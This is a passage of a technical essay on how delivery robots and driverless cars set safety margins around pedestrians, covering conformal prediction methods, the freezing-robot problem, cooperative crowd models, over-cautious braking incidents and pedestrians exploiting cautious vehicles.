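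*Learning When to Adapt* (2026) describes a robot that monitors whether each pedestrian is responding to it and relies on cooperation only from those who appear to be. Its estimator was correct about 85% of the time across the test scenarios, compared with 72% for a method that interprets people's movements through a fixed model of goals and safety. The gap was smaller on Agrawal and colleagues' recordings of real people near a moving robot, with scores of 73% and 69%. Guessing would score 50% on those recordings.

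## Setting safety margins from past prediction errors

The β method adjusts how much a robot relies on one kind of walking model. Conformal prediction works with any forecasting model, because it needs only a record of how far off the model's past forecasts were. It uses that record to calculate a radius, and the planner keeps the robot outside a circle of that radius around each forecast position. If future encounters are like the recorded ones, the circle will contain the person at least as often as the designers specified, such as 95% of the time. This holds even for an inaccurate model, because larger past errors produce a larger radius.

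### From a list of errors to a radius

In the simplest version, split conformal prediction, engineers train the model on some of their recordings and hold back n encounters to measure its errors. They then proceed as follows:

1. Choose d, the share of encounters in which the person may end up outside the circle.
2. Run the model on each held-back encounter and measure how far the forecast position was from the real one at a fixed moment, such as 3.5 seconds ahead.
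3. Sort the n errors from smallest to largest.
4. Use the error at place k in the list as the radius, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − d)⌉ and the brackets mean rounding up.

With 199 encounters and a d of 5%, k is 190, so the radius is the 190th smallest error. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives a short proof that this works. If the encounters are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, the next person's error is equally likely to have any rank among all 200 errors, so it has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 190.

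At the crossing, the robot predicts that the woman will be 0.7 metres short of the conflict zone when the robot leaves it. If past errors along her line of travel follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.4 metres, and we ignore sideways errors, the 95% radius is about 0.78 metres. The circle around her predicted position then reaches 8 centimetres into the zone, so the robot yields.

But that radius also includes errors from people who were slower than forecast, and they were never in danger. The method accepts other measures of error, so the engineers could record only how far people got ahead of their forecast positions. With the same model, recordings and d, the 95% margin would then be 0.66 metres, 4 centimetres short of the zone, and the robot would go first.

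### How many encounters it takes

The list must have at least k errors, which requires n to be at least 1/d − 1. If d is 5%, n must be at least 19, and with exactly 19 encounters the radius is the largest of the 19 errors. With only 18 encounters, k is still 19, but there is no 19th smallest error, so the circle has to be infinitely large.

The robot has to avoid the woman throughout the crossing, so it needs a circle for every step of the forecast. If the forecast has twelve steps, engineers can divide the 5% equally among them, which gives each step a d of about 0.42%. The chance that at least one circle fails is at most the sum of the twelve chances, so it stays within 5%. A d of this size requires at least 239 encounters.

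Setting d to one in a million, the break-even limit for a $20,000 injury, requires data from 999,999 encounters, even to cover a single moment. The radius would then be the largest error in the data. If one of those people had broken into a 5-metre-per-second sprint when the model predicted an ordinary walk, the radius at 3.5 seconds would be at least 12.6 metres, and the robot would yield to almost everyone.

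The robot may not need such a small d, because a person outside the circle isn't necessarily in the robot's way, and the robot can still brake. With the 99.9% braking success assumed earlier, a d of one in a thousand is enough. That d requires 999 encounters for a single moment, or 11,999 for twelve moments.

Binny and Dixit (2025) point out in *Who Moved My Distribution?* that the guarantee also averages over the recordings a company might happen to collect. One company's 19 encounters may include only pedestrians who are easy to predict, and its circles will then be too small for as long as it uses them. With 19 encounters and a d of 5%, the circles have about a one-in-seven chance of containing fewer than 90% of people. With 999 encounters, the chance that they contain fewer than 93% is below 1%.

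### A planner built on the circles

Much of the later work builds on *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2022). Its planner looks for the best path that stays at least the robot's usual safe distance plus the radius from every forecast position. If the planner finds such a path for the whole trip at the start, the robot will keep its usual safe distance throughout with probability at least 1 − d. The paper demonstrates the planner with a simulated mobile robot and a simulated self-driving car at an intersection full of pedestrians.

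Forecasts are less accurate further into the future, so the circles for distant moments are large, and there may be no path that avoids them all. The planner therefore replans at every step, using new forecasts and smaller circles. To cover the whole trip, however, it has to divide d by the number of steps. A trip of 1,000 steps at 0.4 seconds each lasts less than seven minutes, but with a d of 5% the planner needs at least 19,999 recordings to cover it.

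The proof assumes that the recordings come from the same distribution as the new encounters, and that the robot's movements don't change how people move. Lindemann and colleagues consider the second assumption approximately true for a car that drives too conservatively to affect pedestrians' movements. That assumption is much less plausible for a robot that has just decided to go first.

The guarantee fails if the first assumption does, because the new error is no longer equally likely to take each place in the ranking. At the railway station in the earlier example, people are typically 0.7 metres further along than forecast. The robot's 0.78-metre circles therefore contain about 58% of them instead of 95%, but the radius is fixed, so the robot's confidence does not fall.

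### Changing the radius after each miss

Adaptive conformal methods keep measuring errors while the robot works. *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling* uses a simple rule to update the radius R:

new R = R + γ × (miss − d)

Here miss is 1 if the person ended up outside the circle and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the size of the adjustment. If d is 10% and γ is 10 centimetres, R grows by 9 centimetres after a miss and shrinks by 1 centimetre after a hit. R therefore stays about the same when one forecast in ten misses.

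Adding up the changes over T forecasts gives the long-run guarantee:

share of misses = d + (final R − first R) / (γ × T)

Suppose R starts at 0.5 metres and never exceeds 5 metres, because no forecast is ever off by more than that. There can then be at most 45 more misses than planned. These could raise the miss rate from 10% to 14.5% over 1,000 forecasts, but to less than 10.5% over 10,000. This limit doesn't depend on any assumption about how people behave, so it also holds at the railway station.

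However, the guarantee limits only how often misses happen, not when. A robot that drew an enormous circle nine times out of ten, and no circle the tenth time, would also meet a 10% target.

*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents* (2022) describes a planner that instead adjusts the permitted share of misses, then uses a list of recent errors to find the matching radius. The permitted share changes by γ × (d − miss). With a d of 10% and a γ of 0.05, each miss lowers the share by 4.5 percentage points. Three misses in a row take it from 10% to below zero, which makes the circle infinite. Guo and colleagues saw this happen repeatedly when they tested the method on changing crowds.

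### CoCoNav's separate check

The planner in CoCoNav, Guo and colleagues' system for a four-legged robot, avoids this problem in two ways. It keeps a separate radius for each of its twelve forecast steps and adjusts each one using the latest result and a running total of excess misses. It also penalizes paths that enter the circles instead of ruling them out, so it always has a candidate. A separate check then tests whether the candidate stays outside every circle. If it doesn't, the system checks simpler manoeuvres, such as slowing down or braking while turning. If none passes, the robot brakes and the system records that it had no certified action.

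Guo and colleagues prove an upper limit on the share of steps in which the robot gets too close to someone. The limit is the sum of four terms: d, a start-up allowance, the share of steps in which the robot had lost track of someone nearby, and the share in which it had no certified action. The proof puts no limit on the last two, and both probably rise in a dense crowd. The start-up allowance shrinks slowly, roughly halving between the thousandth step and the millionth.

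In simulation, the robot crossed a 10-metre by 10-metre area with 4, 8 or 12 pedestrians. In every setting, it reached its goal in at least 80% of trips and collided in no more than 10%. With eight people walking toward it, it took 39 seconds on average, while the older adaptive planner took 102 seconds and never finished within the time limit.

These rates come from only ten trips per setting. Even if the robot completes all ten without a collision, its true collision rate could be as high as 26%. With eight people walking in all directions, the robot had a collision in one trip out of ten in the main comparison and in two out of ten in a later one. It reached its goal every time, so a trip counted as successful could include a collision. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the circles don't allow for errors in detecting and tracking people.

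### Adaptive circles in unfamiliar crowds

The robot in *Towards Generalizable Safety* learned to navigate by trial and error in simulation, where it received a penalty for entering the circles. For each person and each forecast step, its software runs several versions of the update rule with different values of γ and favors the versions that have recently worked best.

The researchers tested it among 20 simulated people in an area 12 metres square. A robot without the circles completed 92.7% of its trips. Telling the robot how large the circles were raised this to 94.1%, and penalizing it for entering them raised it to 96.9%. So most of the improvement came from changing how the robot responded to its uncertainty. With the penalty, the average trip took 17.5 seconds instead of 12.9, about a third longer.

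Collisions occurred in 2.9% of trips in familiar conditions and in 5.7% when people walked in groups. When a fifth of the people could rush at up to 2 metres per second, the rate rose to 12.8%, whether the forecasts came from a neural network or from assuming constant velocity. This was still about half the collision rate of the robot without circles.

In *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction*, Li, Guo and Li (2026) tested the same method under harsher changes in crowd movement. The method's collision rate rose from 2.7% in familiar conditions to 20% when streams of people merged, 27% when people crossed the robot's route quickly, and 30% when most people sped up partway through.

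They also measured how often the circles contained people, aiming for 90%. In the crossing test, eleven or twelve people walked across the route at nearly twice the robot's top speed. The circles for the next step contained 88% of people after 2.5 seconds, 52% after 10 seconds and 91% after 20 seconds. By the time coverage recovered, the average circle had twice the area it had when coverage was worst. A 1-metre cap on the radius, which also voids the theoretical guarantee, may explain part of the shortfall. But this kind of method always has some delay, because the radius grows only after people have left the circle.

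Li and colleagues got better results by replacing the circles with ellipses that stretch in the direction of the largest past errors. After 10 seconds in the crossing test, the ellipses contained 74% of people and covered about half the area of the circles. With otherwise identical training, the ellipses cut collisions from 25.5% of trips to 21.4%. That is still far too many collisions, but the comparison shows that a margin can be made safer without enlarging it in every direction.

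### Enlarging the radius in advance

Robust conformal methods allow for a shift before anyone has ended up outside a predicted circle. If the engineers know errors in the new place can be at most 0.7 metres larger, they can add 0.7 metres to the radius. At the station, the radius would grow from 0.78 to 1.48 metres, and the circles would again contain at least 95% of people.

A shift can also mean that a few people do something entirely new. If up to 2% of people might do this, the engineers can choose a radius that covers 97% of the recorded encounters instead of 95%. If the share could be 5% or more, no finite radius is large enough to guarantee 95% coverage.

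Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) note in *When Environments Shift* that it is impossible to know how large the shift might be without prior knowledge. They find a measurable quantity that changes with the shift, such as traffic density or visibility, and train a generative model to produce realistic forecast errors for any value of it. The robot measures the current value, generates matching errors and calculates a radius from them. It then enlarges the radius to allow for differences between the generated errors and real ones. The researchers estimate those differences from a small amount of data from the new environment or, if there is none, from the most similar environments they know.

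They tested this on a simulated vehicle in a two-lane corridor with two moving obstacles. They created ten environments by changing where the obstacles were heading and making them slightly faster, trained the generative model on five of them, and aimed for 90% coverage. When the vehicle planned its whole route at the start, a fixed radius led to frequent safety violations. Generated errors without the extra allowance also led to some violations. With the allowance, the regions met the 90% target in all ten environments, and the vehicle was almost always safe.

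Frequent replanning prevented many of the collisions even when the regions were too small. However, generating enough errors raised the total computing time per step from 42 milliseconds for planning alone to as much as half a second. A pedestrian walks 0.7 metres in half a second, which is the whole gap at the crossing. The researchers also measured the shift by the obstacles' average sideways speed, which tracked the change well because they had designed the environments that way. On a real sidewalk, traffic density may be a poor predictor of whether someone is about to run for a bus.

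### When the robot's plan changes how people walk

All these methods can fail if people react to the robot, because prediction errors recorded while the robot usually stopped may not reflect how people behave once it starts going first. Rahaman and colleagues leave this kind of shift to future work.

Huang and colleagues address it by simulating people's reactions while the robot is planning. The robot makes an initial plan with no margin, simulates how people nearby would respond, and calculates a radius from the forecast errors in the simulation. It then replans with that radius and repeats the process, up to a set number of rounds.

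In 100 simulated trips among ten people, this produced circles that contained a person through all five forecast steps 93% of the time. Circles from recordings without a robot did so 85% of the time, above the theoretical minimum of 75%. The better circles made little difference to the trips, as the robot reached its goal without a collision in 98 of them, compared with 99 for the simpler method.

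The safety guarantee gave no useful limit on the chance of a collision in this test, because the limit came to 250%. The guarantee applies only if the plan and the simulated reactions settle, and the limit is d times the number of people times the number of steps, which here were 5%, ten and five. A limit of 5% would require a d of 0.1%, and so larger circles. The simulated people in the test also followed the same rules as the people in the robot's own simulation, so the results don't show what happens when real pedestrians react differently.

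Binny and Dixit collect new data instead of simulating reactions during planning. They operate the robot with one radius, record the errors, calculate a new radius, move most of the way toward it and repeat. They prove that the radius settles if each change in it causes a smaller change in the next radius. For example, suppose the 95% error is 0.4 metres when the robot uses no margin, and grows by 5 centimetres for every 10 centimetres of margin. If the robot adopts each new radius in full, the radius goes from 0 to 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.75 metres, and approaches 0.8. If the error grew by 12 centimetres for every 10 centimetres of margin, the radius would increase without limit.

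They tested it in simulation with vehicles that avoided one another. In the test with two vehicles, calibrating only once made the circles far too large. The circles failed to contain the other vehicle only 0.3% of the time, although the target allowed 15%. The vehicles sometimes blocked each other, so only 90.5% of trips succeeded. Repeated calibration raised the success rate to 96.5%, with collisions in 0.5% of trips.

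In the test with three vehicles, all of which used margins, the circles missed 40% of the time after a single calibration, against a target of 10%. Repeated calibration cut the miss rate to 11%, and retraining the forecasting model in each round cut it to 7%. Without retraining, the circles began to change again when the researchers ran more rounds.

So engineers can't tell in advance whether a radius from old recordings will be too large or too small. They could recalibrate a sidewalk robot in the same way, but each round would expose people to a margin that might be too small. The robot could start with a large margin and reduce it gradually, though people might still be getting used to each new margin when the round ended.

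### Adjusting caution instead of circles

Many forecast errors don't matter to the robot. If someone behind it turns unexpectedly, an adaptive circle grows, although the robot was never going to hit her. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, therefore adjust the robot's behavior directly. They give the planner a setting, λ, which makes it bolder when it is high and more cautious when it is low. After each step, the robot measures a loss ℓ between 0 and 1, which could be 1 if it came within a metre of someone and 0 if it didn't. It then changes the setting:

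new λ = λ + η × (ε − ℓ)

Here ε is the acceptable average loss and η sets how quickly the robot adapts. Each time the robot gets too close, it becomes more cautious, and each uneventful step makes it slightly bolder. Lekeufack and colleagues prove that, after t steps,

average loss ≤ ε + ((first λ − safe λ)/η + K) / t

The proof assumes that some value of λ is safe, meaning that if λ stays at or below that value for K steps, the average loss over those steps is at most ε. If λ starts at 1, the safe value is 0, η is 0.1 and K is 10, the average loss after 1,000 steps can exceed ε by at most 2 percentage points. But on a packed sidewalk, people will walk within a metre of a robot that is standing still, so there may be no safe λ for this loss.

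Lekeufack and colleagues tested the method by sending a simulated robot across a busy area of a campus, among pedestrians from drone recordings. They measured loss by the distance to the nearest person, and aimed to keep that distance at 2 metres or more on average. The robot crossed faster than one using adaptive circles. It also avoided collisions, except when η was close to zero and it adapted too slowly.

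A loss based on average distance can hide contact with people. A robot that stays 2.5 metres from people for four-fifths of its trip and touches someone for the remaining fifth also averages 2 metres. A loss that counts only close approaches would be more useful for deciding when to yield. The recorded pedestrians couldn't react to the robot, so the test also doesn't show how they would have responded as it left them less room.

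Engineers can use another version of the method to choose a fixed λ before the robot goes into service. They replay recorded encounters with different values of λ and pick the least cautious one that keeps the average loss a little below ε. With an ε of 5%, this again takes at least 19 encounters. But they have to work out what would have happened if the robot had acted differently, and a recording can't show how the person would have reacted.

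### An average over encounters

The guarantees differ in what they average over and what they assume.

| Method | What it adjusts | What the guarantee covers | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal, Lindemann and colleagues | Nothing after calibration | A new trip, on average over all trips | New trips resemble the recordings, and the robot doesn't affect people |
| Adaptive circles, *Towards Generalizable Safety* | The radius, after each forecast | The long-run share of people outside the circles, but not collisions | Errors have an upper limit, and the robot runs for long enough |
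| CoCoNav, Guo and colleagues | The radius for each forecast step | The long-run share of steps too close to someone | The robot rarely loses track of people or lacks a certified action |
| Robust conformal, Rahaman and colleagues | The radius, to match the current environment | A new trip in that environment, on average | The shift is no larger than estimated |
| Simulated reactions, Huang and colleagues | The radius, for each plan | The current plan, on average | Real people react like simulated ones, and the plan settles |
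| Repeated calibration, Binny and Dixit | The radius, after each round of trips | Trips with the final radius, on average | The radius settles |
| Conformal decision theory, Lekeufack and colleagues | The robot's caution | The long-run average loss | Some setting is cautious enough |

Rahaman and colleagues argue that their method is stronger than adaptive ones because its guarantee doesn't rely on averaging over time. This is an advantage because the guarantee applies before the robot has had a run of misses. But the guarantee is still an average over everyone the robot might meet in that environment, so it may not hold for a particular child at a particular kerb.

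The circles can contain 95% of people overall, as guaranteed, and still miss every running child. Suppose 2% of the people a robot meets are running children, and all of them end up outside their circles. The guarantee still holds as long as the circles miss no more than about 3% of everyone else.

The average also includes encounters in which the robot yields. If a robot goes first in one encounter out of five and its forecasts miss in 5% of all encounters, every miss could occur when it goes first. Its forecasts would then fail in a quarter of the encounters in which it relied on them. To check for this, a company would have to measure misses separately for the encounters in which the robot went first.

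Adaptive methods also have to miss in order to learn. That is acceptable when a miss means that someone stepped outside a circle several metres from the robot, but not when it means a collision. The update rule also stops being useful when d is very small. If d is one in a million, a single miss enlarges the radius by almost γ, and shrinking it back takes about a million hits. A company can instead let the robot learn from a more frequent and less harmful event, such as a person having to slow down for it, but the guarantee then covers only that event.

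Engineers can partly solve the problem of the running child by calculating a separate radius for children. With a d of 5% and twelve forecast steps, they would need at least 239 recorded encounters with children, and more if they wanted a separate radius for running children. The robot would also have to recognize her as a child, and if she were standing at the kerb, it would have to choose the larger radius before she started to run.

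## What too much caution costs and who pays

A robot that keeps well clear of everyone can end up with no way through. Suppose a delivery robot half a metre wide is on a 3-metre-wide sidewalk, and two people walk toward it side by side, a metre apart. If the robot stays outside a circle of radius 0.78 metres around each of them, the circles block a strip 2.56 metres wide. That leaves a gap of at most 44 centimetres, so the robot stops, although the two people would probably have moved over.

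### Why better forecasts don't prevent freezing

Once a place is busy enough, the planner classes every forward path as unsafe, and the robot either stops or makes unnecessary manoeuvres. Trautman and Krause (2010) called this the "freezing robot" problem in *Unfreezing the Robot*.

Uncertainty is the obvious explanation for why a robot freezes near people. If it forecasts each person separately, the region where each might be grows the further ahead the robot looks, until the regions together cover all the free space. Other engineers had therefore tried to shrink the regions with better models of how people walk. Some fixed the regions at a small size, reasoning that the robot would soon replan anyway.

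Trautman and Krause argued that a robot can freeze even when it knows exactly where everyone will go, so uncertainty has little to do with the problem. Suppose three people, each half a metre wide, walk abreast and evenly spaced along the 3-metre sidewalk. They leave 1.5 metres free, but it is split into four gaps of 37.5 centimetres, each too narrow for the robot.

Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, gives the general argument. If the robot knows the paths of n people in advance, the cost of its best route is

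best cost = the smallest value of c(robot's path, path 1, path 2, …, path n)

where c adds up the length of the route and penalties for collisions. As n grows, more paths fill the same area, so even the best route becomes more and more costly. Uncertainty spreads each person over more of the space, which can only make things worse. In a dense enough crowd, then, no improvement in forecasting individuals will get the robot moving.

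People get through such crowds by making room for one another. In one recording that Trautman shows, a group walking shoulder to shoulder opened up when someone came the other way. A planner that predicts people's movements as if the robot weren't there can't find such a gap, because it doesn't exist until the robot approaches.

### A forecast that includes the robot

Trautman rejects planners that assume everyone will get out of the robot's way, because the robot would then drive as if it controlled the crowd, making it obnoxious and possibly dangerous.

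Trautman and Krause's joint model instead treats the robot as one more walker and forecasts everyone together. It starts with a separate forecast for each walker, then multiplies the probabilities by a factor for every pair of walkers at every moment:

1 − α × e^(−d²/2h²)

Here d is the distance between the two walkers, h sets the size of the safety margin, and α (between 0 and 1) sets its strength. The factor is close to 1 when the walkers are far apart and falls to 1 − α when they are in the same place. The model therefore gives a low probability to any future in which two walkers come too close.

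Suppose α is 0.99 and h is 0.5 metres, and the robot passes midway between two people who are a metre apart. The factor is 0.4 for each person, or 0.16 for both. If they are alongside the robot for three forecast steps, it shrinks to 0.004. If each person moves 25 centimetres aside, it is about 0.098 instead. A sidestep is less likely than walking straight on, though. If 25 centimetres is one standard deviation in each person's own forecast, the two sidesteps multiply the probability by 0.37, which gives 0.036, still nine times as high as 0.004. The model therefore forecasts that the two people will open a gap, and the robot heads for it.

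The robot follows its own path from the most probable combination of paths, replanning as it moves. If someone doesn't make room, her actual movement should gradually outweigh the model's assumption that she will, and the robot should go around her. But this correction has to happen while the robot can still stop.

### Lunchtime in a cafeteria

In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested the model over about three months in a dining hall at Caltech. The robot had to travel 6 metres through the lunchtime crowd between the buffet, the pizza counter and the soda fountain. Overhead cameras tracked everyone, but the planner received data on only the five people most likely to collide with the robot. Customers barely noticed the team's first, slender robot in crowds denser than 0.3 people per square metre, so the team bulked it out to roughly the shape of a human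 torso and gave it a sun hat and a tablet for a face.

They completed 488 runs with five ways of controlling the robot:

- a basic joint model
- a fuller joint model that also forecast which food stations people were heading for
- a non-cooperative planner with similar individual forecasts but no expectation that people would make room
- a reactive planner that drove straight toward the goal and slowed or stopped to avoid people
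- a person with a remote control

If the robot came within a metre of someone and neither was doing anything to avoid a collision, an operator stopped it and the run counted as unsafe.

The non-cooperative planner was unsafe in 63% of its 126 runs, the basic joint model in 28% of 89, and the fuller joint model in 19% of 108. Many of the non-cooperative planner's failures came from too much caution. It had trouble finding a safe path through the crowd, so it made the robot creep along the walls, where the robot couldn't steer precisely enough to avoid hitting things.

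Those percentages exaggerate the difference, because the fuller joint model made more of its runs in sparse crowds. The team also published failure rates for each crowd density. If both joint models had failed at those rates in the same mix of crowds as the non-cooperative planner, the fuller one would have been unsafe in about 32% of runs and the basic one in about 42%. Cooperation still helps, but it halves the failure rate at best, which is less than the threefold improvement implied by the published totals. Above 0.8 people per square metre, where customers stood almost shoulder to shoulder, both kinds of planner consistently failed.

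With the reactive planner, the robot was never unsafe, but in crowds denser than 0.55 people per square metre it stopped and waited for the crowd to thin. With the fuller joint model, it crossed the room at most densities almost as quickly as when a person drove it by remote control.

The operator had to stay within a few metres of the robot, and Trautman and colleagues concede that this probably influenced the crowd. People may make more room for a robot when someone is walking beside it.

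Later planners have had mixed success. Trautman and Patel's *Real Time Crowd Navigation From First Principles of Probability Theory* reports simulations in which one planner that had learned by trial and error still froze, while another kept moving but collided too often to be used among people. *Frozone* (2020) describes a robot that predicts where it might get trapped or be in people's way and steers around those areas. This reduced freezing by up to 80% in difficult scenarios.

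### When people don't make room

The joint model depends on people doing their share of the avoiding, but in the block-tower study they did less than the robot. Stratton and colleagues also saw the small robot in Michigan get stuck near the tables, where it kept blocking places people were trying to reach. They suspect that people make less room for a small robot than for a large one, which fits the first cafeteria robot, since customers hardly noticed it.

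A robot can still choose where to approach based on a forecast that people will make room, but it needs to detect that a gap has opened before entering it. If the two people on the sidewalk don't move apart as the robot comes closer, it should stop or go around them, even if its model predicts with high confidence that they will.

### When stopping injures someone else

A vehicle that brakes hard to protect one person can injure another behind it. On April 24, 2024, a Zoox test vehicle in Las Vegas braked harder than it needed to for a cyclist beside it. A motorcyclist who was accelerating, apparently to overtake, hit the vehicle from behind. Four days later in San Francisco, a motorcyclist riding between lanes came up quickly behind another Zoox vehicle and moved across the lane. The software wrongly predicted a collision and braked hard, and the motorcycle hit the vehicle from behind. Both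 vehicles had safety drivers.

NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) closes the investigation that followed, PE24015. The agency found that hard braking by Zoox vehicles had contributed to four collisions. Each involved a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist, and three caused injuries. In March 2025 Zoox filed a recall, 25E019, saying that the software may have reacted "over-cautiously" and braked unnecessarily hard. The company had already installed corrected software in its test vehicles in July 2024 and in its driverless ones that November.

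According to a Zoox chronology that NHTSA published, the company had argued that neither problem was a defect, because the situations were rare and the harm was minor. NHTSA closed the investigation on March 31, 2025. Eight days later, a Zoox robotaxi crashed in Las Vegas because of an overconfident forecast, so the company had to correct both kinds of error within a year.

The break-even rule counts this kind of harm toward D, the cost of yielding. Suppose a hard stop has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a minor injury, officially valued at $42,600. That adds about 4 cents to the 2-cent delay, and raises the highest acceptable collision probability for a $20,000 injury only from 1 in a million to about 3 in a million. The possible injury is a better reason to yield early and gently than to go first, because slowing gradually gives people behind time to react.

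A stop can also confuse people. *Walking with Robots* (2026) describes earlier research on a "halting problem" in self-driving cars, which often stop for no apparent reason. Other road users then can't tell whether the car is giving way to them or has stopped for something else.

### Playing chicken with a car that always stops

If people know that a vehicle will always stop for them, they have little reason to wait for it. *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016) compares a crosswalk to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other and the first to swerve loses. Pedestrians usually give way to cars today, even when they have priority, because they would be hurt more in a collision and the driver might be drunk or distracted. With a driverless car, they don't have to worry about the driver's condition.

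This table shows the game with invented payoffs, where 1 is the value of going first.

| | Car keeps going | Car yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Pedestrian steps out** | Pedestrian −1,000, car −100 | Pedestrian 1, car 0 |
| **Pedestrian waits** | Pedestrian 0, car 1 | Pedestrian 0, car 0 |

Suppose a pedestrian who steps out gains 1 if the car yields and loses 1,000 if it doesn't. If p is the chance that the car fails to yield, stepping out is worth (1 − p) − 1,000p on average, which is positive only if p is below about 1 in 1,000. If 1 human driver in 100 fails to yield, she waits, because stepping out is worth about −9. But she steps out in front of a driverless car that fails to yield once in 100,000 encounters, because doing so is worth about 0.99.

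Millard-Ball's own model gave the same result. According to UC Santa Cruz's *Driving Change*, the pedestrian gave way to a conventional car but went ahead of a self-driving one. The argument holds only if the car has enough distance to brake and, as The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self Driving Cars Into Traffic Jam Hell* notes, pedestrians can tell which cars are driverless.

Millard-Ball expects cautious self-driving cars to be slow in dense city centres, because people would cross at will and cyclists would cut in front of them. Cities could remove crosswalks and fence off sidewalks to keep traffic moving, or they could design streets for pedestrians, which might lead more people to walk or cycle. Whether it is a problem that people exploit the cars' caution therefore depends partly on whom the street is meant to serve.

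*When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Fox, Camara and colleagues, 2018) models a car and a pedestrian approaching a crossing as a game with many turns. On each turn, each chooses a faster or slower speed and can judge the other's intentions only from the other's position. The model implies that the car must leave some small chance of a collision, or the pedestrian can take advantage of the car every time.

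The table shows that neither the car nor the pedestrian could gain by changing behavior if the car kept going about 1 time in 1,000 and the pedestrian stepped out about 1 time in 100. They would then collide about once in 100,000 encounters. At that rate, a fleet of 100 robots, each with 200 encounters a day, would hit about 70 people a year.

No company could defend using collisions to deter pedestrians from stepping out, but the penalty could be milder. Fox and colleagues even suggest small water pistols. A firm rule that the pedestrian always goes first would also settle who yields, without any threat, because the car gains nothing by driving at someone who is certain to step out. That rule would delay the car.

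### Do people actually take advantage?

Some of the evidence fits the argument. One cafeteria customer noticed the robot turning on the spot to look for a clear path, and kept moving to stay in front of it. For *Is Robot Labor Labor?* (2026), Cheon and Shin watched people in Seoul playfully block delivery robots, and a delivery rider told them that everyone pokes or taps the robots at least once. But these people were playing rather than trying to save time, and they may lose interest as robots become familiar. The Michigan participants who ignored the slow robot are closer to what Millard-Ball describes, because they had work to do and little to fear from the robot.

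However, many more people avoided than approached the robots that Agrawal and colleagues filmed, and pedestrians in Seoul usually stepped aside. None of these studies tested the argument's main prediction, that people will step in front of driverless cars more often once they learn that the cars always stop. A robot maker can't safely assume either that people will exploit its robot or that they will keep out of its way.

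### Waymo's more assertive cars

Waymo has deliberately made its robotaxis less deferential. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at the company, says in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) that it has been trying to make them "confidently assertive". He says this was necessary to expand the service in San Francisco because the city gets so busy, and that cars that are too passive become disruptive. One passenger had avoided taking a Waymo downtown after hers sat for several minutes behind a double-parked car, but she now uses them there. The cars have also learned to cross a double yellow line to get around a stopped delivery truck.

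Marc Schreiber, a pedestrian, was in a crosswalk in front of a Waymo, and the car began to accelerate as soon as he had passed its front. It had yielded to him but left little margin. Starting this quickly might save a second or two at each crossing, but it is safe only if the pedestrian doesn't turn back, for example to pick up something they dropped.

Waymo reports 91% fewer crashes involving serious injury or worse than human drivers have. That is strong evidence that the cars are safe overall, but the figure covers the company's whole record, so it can't show whether the more assertive driving has changed the risk to pedestrians. Ludwick's reason for the change is also about traffic, and a car can avoid blocking a street without pulling away as soon as a pedestrian clears its bumper.

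### Who has to adjust

When a robot and a person are heading for the same space, at least one has to slow down or change course. A robot can look efficient because people are doing this for it. *Responsibility and Engagement* (2025) simulated a robot crossing a 10-metre square among 20 people and measured how much each side did to avoid collisions. A robot that could sense only a metre ahead had a median responsibility score of about 3%, while one that used the social force model scored 33%. A robot that ignored everyone scored zero, and the people had to manoeuvre around it.

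*PopNavShift* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of dividing the work of avoiding collisions between robots and pedestrians, using 7,488 simulated runs on sidewalks, at crossings and in narrow passages. A reactive robot adjusted only when a conflict was close. An early-yielding robot looked further ahead, pulled aside and waited for the person to pass. A reciprocal robot did part of the avoiding and relied on people to do the rest. The researchers also ran every scene without a robot to calculate how much the robot had delayed each pedestrian.

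The researchers gave Gemini 3.7 Flash, a language model, 600 descriptions of invented people and asked how each would react in eight encounters with a robot. They converted the answers into pedestrian profiles with settings such as walking speed, preferred distance and reaction time.

| Outcome | Reactive | Early yielding | Reciprocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 90.3% | 81.5% | 87.8% |
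| Hit a pedestrian | 2.6% | 5.4% | 2.1% |
| Hit a wall or object | 0.1% | 0.0% | 7.1% |
| Ran out of time | 7.0% | 13.0% | 3.1% |
| Robot's travel time | 22.9 s | 28.4 s | 24.2 s |
| Average delay to pedestrians | 1.25 s | 1.06 s | 0.65 s |
| Average delay to the worst-affected tenth | 5.13 s | 4.42 s | 2.80 s |

The early-yielding robot hit pedestrians at least twice as often as the other robots did. This may be because pulling aside took it across other people's paths and kept it on the sidewalk longer. It delayed pedestrians slightly less than the reactive robot did, but more than the reciprocal one. The reciprocal robot had an advantage because the simulated pedestrians used the same kind of reciprocal avoidance. Real people may not avoid robots this way, as in the block-tower study.

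Tan and colleagues then took 202 of the invented people who were in little or no hurry and gave them a deadline, changing nothing else. They checked whether this reversed the ranking of each pair of robots in each setting. The ranking reversed in 8.6% of comparisons when they ranked robots by the robot's travel time, and in 22.4% when they used the average delay to pedestrians. The deadline reduced pedestrians' delays around the reactive and reciprocal robots but increased them around the early-yielding one. A company that compared only its robots' travel times would miss most of these reversals, and might choose the robot that delays commuters most.

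The two measures differed even more with another model of how pedestrians move, at 2.4% against 35.2%. But the researchers didn't check the generated profiles against real people, and the simulation left out groups, wheelchairs and sensor errors. A company therefore can't use these percentages to estimate how often the best choice of robot would change on an actual street, but they are a reason to test with hurried pedestrians as well as relaxed ones.

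In Seoul, Cheon and Shin followed real delivery robots for more than 120 hours over two weeks in a business district and a mixed residential area. Pedestrians typically stepped aside, slowed down or changed direction while the robots kept going, which Cheon and Shin call "robot privilege". When someone was in the way, the robots honked or played a recorded message asking to pass, but they drove silently around dogs, signs, delivery boxes and other robots. One robot honked repeatedly at a man handing out leaflets who was absorbed in his phone, but made a detour around a barking dog.

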